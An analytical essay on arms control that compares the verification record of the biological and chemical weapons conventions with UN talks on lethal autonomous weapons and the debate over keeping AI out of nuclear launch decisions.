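Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969, but the Soviet Union wanted the same treaty to ban chemical weapons too. That November President Nixon renounced biological warfare and limited American work to defence. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*, the Soviet Union accepted a separate biological treaty on 30 March 1971. It would not accept verification provisions, and the United States and Britain dropped them to get its agreement.

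The United States had already decided to give up biological weapons, so it seemed to have little to lose from a treaty without verification. It argued that chemical weapons were the harder problem, because many states kept them to deter chemical attacks and would want proof that others had disarmed. Some governments saw at once that the lack of verification was a weakness. France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the convention by 110 votes to none, partly because it thought the controls inadequate. China, which did not sign at the time, called the convention a "sham".

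A member of the convention that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation of itself. It was also a depositary of the convention, as were Britain and the United States, which meant it kept the official documents. No state used the complaint procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry, while three Council members voted against and ten abstained.

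UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies three layers of compliance measures (legally binding, politically binding and voluntary) and a missing fourth, verification. Since the late 1980s, members have been expected to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories. The Soviet Union took part in these exchanges while concealing one of the largest weapons programmes in the world.

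### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work after signing the convention. In 1973 its leaders approved a new organisation, Biopreparat, which officially developed vaccines and medicines. It did make real medicines, which made its cover story more believable. Biopreparat ran dozens of institutes and factories, while the defence ministry kept its own laboratories. Estimates of the whole programme's workforce range from about 25,000 to more than 60,000.

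In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a closed industrial city in the Urals with a military biological laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation in 1980, the Soviet government replied that people had eaten contaminated meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors to America to defend this account. Some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the account plausible.

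The security service had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. These showed that the victims had breathed the bacteria in. Meselson led a team to the city in 1992 and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson and colleagues, 1994) reports that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line. This evidence settled the cause of the outbreak, but it came fifteen years after the outbreak and only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

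Governments learned about the wider programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were also cheating, and that he changed his mind only after touring American sites in December 1991. If his account is right, the lack of inspections helped keep the Soviet programme going, because its scientists could not see that the United States had stopped.

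After Pasechnik's defection, George H. W. Bush and Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately. They wanted Gorbachev to stay in power and other arms talks to succeed, so they did not take the matter to the Security Council or impose sanctions. American and British experts visited several Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and their hosts denied doing any weapons work.

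Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the convention, and he ordered it to stop. He also said publicly that military work had caused the outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the regional Communist Party chief at the time. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to mutual visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories. Later Russian governments retreated from Yeltsin's admission. Since 2021 the United States has stated in its compliance reports that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

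Pasechnik defected fourteen years after the convention entered into force in 1975. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated game, a delay that long means the discount factor must be at least 0.95 for compliance to be worthwhile, and even this assumes that the other side punishes the cheater once it finds out. As Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol*, the lack of an enforcement mechanism undermined the treaty.

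The convention's record outside the Soviet Union looks better. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily reports from Geneva, credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. Lewis offers a different reason for restraint: the weapons are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. Either explanation could account for the small number of known programmes, so that number cannot show how much the treaty contributed.

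### Inspectors for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also defines banned weapons by their purpose, but it adds lists of chemicals, compulsory declarations and an inspectorate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has about 500 staff, while the biological convention's support unit had three in 2022.

Eight countries declared chemical weapons stockpiles totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, over 90 per cent of it Russian or American. OPCW inspectors watched the destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extended deadline. No other treaty has led great powers to destroy a whole class of their weapons of mass destruction under international inspection. By the 1990s neither country placed much military value on its chemical weapons, which made it easier to promise to destroy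 them, but the inspectors still gave each country proof that the other was keeping its promise.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could verify only what states declared. Six months after it confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile, someone used a nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

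The treaty provides challenge inspections for suspicions like these. Any member can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours. This makes an inspection harder to block than a Security Council resolution, yet no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, could face a challenge in return, and would strengthen the accused state's position if inspectors found nothing. The accused state might also have time to move anything it wanted to hide.

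Syria tested the ban on chemical weapons most severely. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, weeks after a nerve agent attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. International teams removed about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals by mid-2014. But the government kept using chlorine against its opponents, and in April 2017 it used a nerve agent on the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found the government responsible. Russia and China had already vetoed sanctions, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the investigators' mandate.

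OPCW members then bypassed the Council. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These measures did Syria little harm, but they produced an official record of who had used the weapons. After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in, and the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, about four times as many as Syria had originally declared.

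### The failed inspection protocol

The discovery of Iraq's programme and progress on chemical disarmament led members of the biological convention to reconsider inspections. A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty. Formal negotiations on a protocol began in 1995 and lasted 24 sessions. Revill, Borrie and Lennane (2022), in *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, note that the last full draft still had more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets around disputed wording. In 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text.

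The United States rejected the text that July because it considered the arrangement ineffective. It also wanted to protect secrets about its defences against biological attack, and American drug and biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would steal commercial information. More effective inspections would have put more of these secrets at risk. This trade-off between detection and secrecy places modern biotechnology in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Chemical companies had been more willing to accept inspectors. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN inspector in Iraq quoted by Revill and colleagues, attributes this partly to "historical guilt" about the industry's part in chemical warfare.

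Supporters of the protocol replied that it did not have to expose every hidden laboratory. Declarations and visits would have forced a cheating state to maintain a false account of its buildings and staff, which would have been difficult to sustain for long with a programme as large as the Soviet one. They also pointed out that the chemical treaty lets an inspected state cover sensitive equipment. Dando and Whitby (2025), who worked on the issue as outside experts in the 1990s, still hope that governments will take up the task again.

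The supporters have the better argument about large programmes, but the American objection is stronger for small ones. Blaming Washington alone would be unfair, because other major powers shared some of its concerns and several other states had also criticised Tóth's text. Most Western governments had already stopped using the word "verification" in the talks.

About six weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomb, without live agent. Officials called this defensive research, but critics doubted that the treaty allowed it, because its clause on weapons has no exception for protective purposes. If another country had done the same work in secret, the United States would probably have suspected a weapons programme.

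### The negotiations in 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce it by "pioneering an AI verification system". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a disarmament specialist's blog post, found little substance in the announcement. At a lunchtime event in Geneva in December 2025, Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations and flag worrying research. He mentioned verification in his closing paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The members' annual meeting that month ended after one day because Russia had blocked its agenda.

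By late August 2026 the working group had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The figure overstates the group's progress, because it works by consensus and members can withdraw their agreement to any part until they accept the whole. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" measures. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) identifies export controls as deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological technology, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme.

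Even if members agreed on the full draft, it would not create inspections. It would set up bodies to review new science and promote cooperation, and another working group to consider verification. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December, and members had five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a video message at the opening that technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it".

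Revill and colleagues doubt that governments should simply revive the 2001 protocol. They propose a new study of verification technology, clearer procedures for handling complaints and a larger staff. Lewis is more sceptical about any agreement on AI and biological weapons. He thinks one would need the consent of the major nuclear powers, and that the UN has too many members to be a good place to start.

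### How far biology resembles AI

A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can employ the same microbiologists and use the same equipment, and the Biopreparat organisation did both kinds of work. AI engineers who build a system to analyse satellite images of crops could likewise adapt it to find missile launchers, in the same office and on the same computers.

A purpose-based ban works less well for AI-controlled weapons, however. The biological convention permits no military use except protection, so any biological weapon an inspector finds is a breach. But armed forces use AI openly and lawfully for many tasks, and a government could truthfully describe its launch software as defensive. A useful rule would have to specify how much of the launch decision the software may make, whatever its purpose.

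The two technologies also leave different evidence. The Sverdlovsk leak left bodies, dead livestock and tissue samples that scientists could examine years later. Software given authority over a launch need not leave any trace outside the command system, and its owner can restore the old version before an inspection. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and produced two important defectors in its first two decades. A small team could change launch software, which would leave fewer people who might defect. Training the most advanced AI models, however, takes large data centres of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than a biological laboratory. Counting those chips could reveal who is able to build such models, but a finished launch program might run on a few ordinary computers inside a command bunker.

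## United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2026

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets, although treaties ban biological and chemical weapons for the states that have joined them. Governments have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that lets states add a protocol for each kind of weapon. The convention does not cover nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but the talks are the longest attempt by governments to settle how much control people must keep over a weapon. Some researchers also argue that a large enough group of autonomous drones would itself be a weapon of mass destruction.

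### Thirteen years of expert meetings

The talks began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict, which forbids attacks on civilians) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that people remain responsible for using them because a machine cannot be held accountable. The principles are not binding and do not prohibit any weapon, so every military power could accept them without changing its plans.

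In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate the rest. That November the CCW parties gave the expert group three years to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so states that wanted either one could accept the task. The parties hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, according to the Netherlands Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, but it took until 4 September 2026.

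The September text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator intervening. This description excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack decide on the specific target and timing. The text says states should keep these systems under a responsible human command, limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to switch the systems off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment too much. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the official documents.

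The December 2025 draft of the definition, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final text requires only that they operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that in a modern network one sensor may spot a target, another computer may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire. The machines that make up the "system" can then change from one attack to the next. Inspectors would not know which machines to inspect, although lawyers could still work with the definition.

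The text contains no agreed prohibition on any type of autonomous weapon. Austria complained at a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought major changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, called the result "monumental". The text is the first detailed description of these weapons that all the main military powers have accepted, but they accepted it after removing most of what might have constrained them.

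### What the governments want

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that a non-binding document would be best, because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The first argument has some force for technical standards, which go out of date quickly, but less against a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, which would not depend on any particular technology. The American position also leaves the country free to build autonomous weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October.

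Russia opposes new restrictions more firmly. It told the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons can make attacks more lawful, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. It also said that discussing the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Russia has a practical reason to prefer the CCW, where the consensus rule lets any party block a decision.

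China takes a position between these two and the treaty's supporters. At the same meeting it supported continuing to develop rules for new technologies within the CCW, and said it expected the review conference to agree on the group's next mandate by consensus. Since 2018 it has said it would accept a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but it describes them very narrowly. The weapon must be lethal, work without any human intervention, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed its makers' expectations. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would be the kind of easy promise that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about.

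European governments are divided. France, Germany and Italy joined a group of 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. At the conference, France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The United States and Russia were therefore less isolated than campaigners sometimes suggest.

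Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a treaty. They thought further discussion would only repeat old arguments, and that states should settle the remaining points while negotiating. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, asked for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot predict and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. The first ban follows fairly directly from law that every government says it accepts, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will attack cannot judge whether the attack is lawful. That ban had broad support in the expert group but was dropped from the September text.

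### The Seventh Review Conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. On the first day Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The delegates never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and spent the week in informal sessions. They had three proposals for the expert group's next task:

| Proposal | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
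|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-state group | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the treaty's supporters made concessions on the last night. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account agrees with other reports on the main points. By Friday the proposed protocol had become a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. It then became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. In the text on the screen at about two in the morning, the group was still to "negotiate" an instrument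 "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

Under the final decision, the group must draw up, by consensus, an instrument that sets out the principles and requirements of humanitarian law for lethal autonomous weapons and how to apply them. The group must consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether the law needs to be codified or developed. It will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for ten more days in 2028. In its 2028 report to the parties, it must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

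The mandate leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding, whether it will ban any weapons, and how much control a person must have over them. It also sets no date for adopting the finished instrument. The group needs consensus to adopt its report, and by the convention's practice the parties also need consensus to adopt a protocol, so the United States or Russia could block a treaty at either stage.

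Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a "significant step forward", according to Jurist, a legal news service. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, called it an "empty agreement". The group's task has grown, since it must now write the instrument rather than just list what might go into it. But Guterres had asked for a finished treaty by 2026, and the states have not yet agreed to begin negotiating one.

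### Votes in the General Assembly

Votes in the General Assembly show what states support when no one can block the result. The Assembly's First Committee, in which every UN member has a seat, has voted on autonomous weapons each year since 2023:

| Year | What the resolution did | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Asked the secretary-general to report on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Against |
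| 2024 | Arranged consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Against |
| 2025 | Urged the CCW group to finish its text, with a view to negotiations | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Against |
| 2026 | Called on CCW parties to advance to negotiations | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against |

The full Assembly adopted the first three resolutions by similar margins. In 2026 Belarus, Israel and North Korea joined the United States and Russia in voting no (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China abstained.

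The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty. The 2026 resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. Britain and Japan have been among the governments resisting binding rules. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, is a better measure, though it includes some states that are merely open to the idea. In one week of talks in early 2026, the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the draft text rose from just over 40 to more than 70, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation.

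The United States also changed its vote on a broader resolution about military AI, which covers uses such as intelligence analysis and planning as well as weapons. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted the first version by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The United States voted for it, and Russia and North Korea voted against. A year later the Assembly passed a second version, resolution 80/58, by another large majority, but the United States voted no. It also opposed the separate resolution on nuclear command that month. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A new administration's view of the UN therefore probably explains the changed vote better than the resolution's text, which created no obligations.

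### AI on the battlefield

Armed forces kept using AI while diplomats argued over its definition. In Ukraine, the most common use is only to keep some drones on course for the last few hundred metres towards a target the pilot has already picked, because jamming often cuts the radio link between drone and pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Because a person has chosen the target, these drones are not autonomous weapons in the sense used in the September text, but neither army would readily give up a technology that could improve hit rates this much.

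Evidence that drones choose their own targets is thinner. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. Ukraine's military intelligence service said in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Saker had drones to sell, and the intelligence service was assessing an enemy's weapon from wreckage, which can show what a drone was able to do but not how its operators used it. According to the Associated Press, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale.

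In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026, American forces used a different kind of AI. The Maven system, supplied by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images with other intelligence and suggests targets to officers. In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University reported that an American army unit using Maven could do with about 20 people the targeting work that took more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Planners can prepare target lists months ahead, so this rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, but it leaves little time to check whether an old list is still correct.

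One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

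The public evidence does not settle what AI contributed. Outdated intelligence can put a school on a target list without any software, and armies made such mistakes long before Maven. But if officers approved the target because a system presented it, they were formally in charge but lacked the information needed for human control. A treaty based on the September text would probably not have applied to the Minab strike, since people apparently chose the target and the time. The Geneva talks therefore leave out the form of military AI that has so far had the most influence on a major war. Resolution 80/58 covers it but is only a recommendation.

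### Whether drone swarms are weapons of mass destruction

In a swarm, many drones share information and coordinate their movements. Zachary Kallenborn, an American researcher on drones, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that large, armed and fully autonomous swarms count as such weapons because they could kill large numbers of people and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Autonomy is essential to the argument because a thousand piloted drones need roughly a thousand pilots, while software can direct any number. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has estimated that a single truck or cargo aircraft could carry about a million small lethal drones, with two or three people in charge of them.

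The 1948 definition includes future weapons that are comparable in destructive effect to the atomic bomb or to the other weapons on its list. A rough calculation shows how large a swarm would have to be:

deaths = number of drones × share that reach the target area × share of those that kill someone

If 30 per cent of drones got through and half of those each killed one person, a swarm of 10,000 would kill 1,500 people. At that rate, it would take about 467,000 drones to kill 70,000 people, a low estimate of the deaths at Hiroshima, but only about 33,000 to kill 5,000, the usual figure for Iraq's 1988 chemical attack on the Kurdish town of Halabja. Ukraine made about two million drones in 2024, so industry could supply such numbers, but it is less clear that anyone could launch and coordinate them together. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used swarm software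 more than 100 times, typically with three drones.

The shares in this calculation are guesses, and defences could make them much smaller. Guns, nets, jammers and lasers all stop drones, though a large swarm might overwhelm them, while almost nothing protects a city from a nuclear warhead. Another objection is that there is no obvious size at which a swarm becomes a weapon of mass destruction, whereas even a small nuclear bomb is one. The threshold would be somewhere between three drones and half a million, and a government could stay below any threshold by keeping its drones in separate units. Bombers raise the same difficulty. American aircraft killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, and the commission that defined weapons of mass destruction three years later left bombers out.

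Swarms also need not be indiscriminate. One built to attack warships might kill fewer civilians than the missiles it replaced. This answers Kallenborn's point about discrimination for some swarms, but not for those designed to hunt people. Software that can recognise a person could also select people by age, sex or dress. A very large swarm designed to hunt people would meet the 1948 test, but nobody has shown that they possess one. The drones in use today do not meet the test, although over months they have killed and wounded a great many people.

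The label "weapon of mass destruction" would have fewer legal consequences than its supporters may hope. A few treaties that use the phrase would apply, such as the 1967 ban on placing such weapons in orbit, but the biological and chemical weapons conventions and nuclear safeguards would not. The label's main value would be its stigma, which might be better attached to autonomous weapons that target people, regardless of how many are used. That would be close to the ban the Red Cross already wants, and it would avoid having to set a minimum number. Either rule would be hard to verify, because the same drone can operate with or without a pilot's approval depending on its settings.

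### A treaty without the military powers

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as opponents of landmines did. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened its rules on mines but would not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to sign a ban in 1997. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it that December. In Deen (2026), *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, says that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do the same for autonomous weapons. He expects their choice to depend on what the expert group achieves by 2028.

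Such a treaty would not legally bind the United States, Russia, China or Israel unless they joined, and none of the four has joined the landmine ban. A new protocol to the CCW would also bind only the states that joined it. By May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 members had joined its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Russia and the United States could let others adopt a protocol and then stay out of it. They fought hard over the word "negotiate", which suggests they expect a treaty to cause them some trouble even if they never sign.

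The landmine ban influenced states that had not joined it for a time, but it held least well where members faced a powerful state that had never accepted it. Legal trade in the banned mines nearly stopped, and the United States hardly used them after 1991. But Russia has laid mines across Ukraine since 2022, and in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence.

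Autonomous weapons are harder to restrain by treaty than mines were. Armies could do without mines fairly easily in the 1990s, and the injured people in Cambodia and Angola made the harm obvious. Autonomous drones are becoming more useful each year, and the victim of an attack usually cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target. Without that evidence, states outside the treaty would face little shame for ignoring its rule. The treaty could still influence parts suppliers in member states and allies that fight alongside the United States.

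Japan has argued since 2024 that rules will be effective only if the states with advanced technology take part. Its neighbours show why this matters, since Russia and North Korea voted against the 2026 resolution and China abstained. But the participation of technologically advanced states has so far produced a text without prohibitions, and each year more armies come to depend on the weapons. The supporters could reduce the harm from this delay by drafting their own treaty while the expert group works. The states inside the CCW would then know that a treaty could be opened for signature if the 2028 report contains only guidelines.

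## Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons leave out nuclear weapons, and no treaty limits what software may do in a nuclear launch. Since 2024 several governments have instead promised to keep humans in control of the decision to launch. How much such a promise rules out depends on where AI is used in the chain of command. A president who alone decides whether to fire may still rely on machines for everything he or she knows about an incoming attack.

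### From the sensors to the missile

Nuclear command begins with detecting an attack. American satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and can report a launch within about a minute, and radars pick up the missiles some minutes later. Computers have filtered such data since the late 1950s by following rules that programmers wrote. Newer AI learns patterns from many examples, and it could sort the data faster and perhaps notice preparations for an attack. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help his staff handle growing amounts of information but must never make the decisions. His remarks confirm that the United States plans to use AI in nuclear command, but they don't establish which AI systems, if any, already process warning data.

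China is building its own warning system. According to a Pentagon report of December 2025, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. That warning could let China fire before the first warheads landed, so its leaders may soon face the same short deadlines as American and Russian leaders. The Pentagon's estimate is not evidence that AI does any of the detecting or alerting.

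In the next step, assessment, officers judge whether the signals amount to an attack. AI could merge satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single estimate, and the American plan to connect nuclear command with a wider AI-assisted network suggests that the United States is moving toward this. Staff then present the leader with options, mostly attack plans they prepared in peacetime. There is no public evidence that AI has drafted nuclear options for a real leader. The nearest known case is the Maven system, which suggested conventional targets in the war with Iran.

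In the United States only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and he proves his identity with a code. In December 2024 Congress declared it national policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decision. No public evidence suggests that any government has let AI give the order.

The order then goes out as a coded message to crews in submarines, bombers and underground launch centres, who check the code before they fire. AI could route messages around damaged links or look for intruders in the network. It is less useful in the last step, delivery, because a ballistic missile flies to coordinates that people set before launch, and nobody can call it back. It might be more useful for weapons that manoeuvre. Chinese researchers have published studies of neural networks for steering hypersonic gliders, but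 these studies are not evidence that such a weapon is in service.

### Perimeter, Poseidon and an American "dead hand"

The strongest claims about machines that can start a nuclear war concern Russia. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the real system behind the "Dead Hand" stories, so that it could retaliate even if an American strike killed its leaders. Perimeter entered service in 1985. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who worked on Soviet launch communications.

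In his account, the leadership would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions, and the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it would pass launch authority to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. If they decided to fire, special rockets would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

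Soviet designers had also considered a version without the officers, but by most accounts the military leadership rejected it. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said that Russia had improved it. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the "Dead Hand" in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in July 2025. These statements make it likely that some form of Perimeter survives. None shows that it uses AI in the modern sense or that it can fire without a person, although nobody outside Russia can rule out either possibility.

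Poseidon is an uncrewed torpedo with a nuclear reactor and a nuclear warhead, and Russia says it can cross an ocean to strike a coast. Russian television showed a page of the design in 2015, apparently by accident, and Vladimir Putin announced the weapon in 2018. In October 2025 he said that it had run on its own reactor in a test for the first time. Radio hardly penetrates deep water, so a torpedo on such a long voyage very likely steers itself, but that is not evidence that Poseidon would choose its own target or decide whether to attack. People would presumably make both decisions before launch, though it is unknown whether Russia could stop the torpedo afterwards.

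In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), the American defence academics Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an AI system, outside the US government's plans, that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance. They argued that warning times might become too short for a president to decide how to respond. Soon afterwards, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said nuclear command was the one area that made him pause, though he wanted AI almost everywhere else in the armed forces. From 1967 to 1991 the United States kept rockets that could broadcast a launch order if other links failed, but people had to record the order and launch the rockets.

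### Why governments automate

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 15 or less. Detection, assessment and briefing take up part of that time, and the crews need several minutes to fire, which might leave an American president six to ten minutes to decide. He faces that limit only if he wants to launch the land-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them. A government willing to retaliate later, from submarines, can take longer.

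Leaders also fear that the first strike will kill them. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders believed that the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to base in West Germany could reach Moscow in under ten minutes. North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. This probably means that officers would follow orders they already hold, since there is no public evidence that a machine would launch the strike. The killing of Iran's supreme leader in February 2026 has probably made the fear more concrete for other governments.

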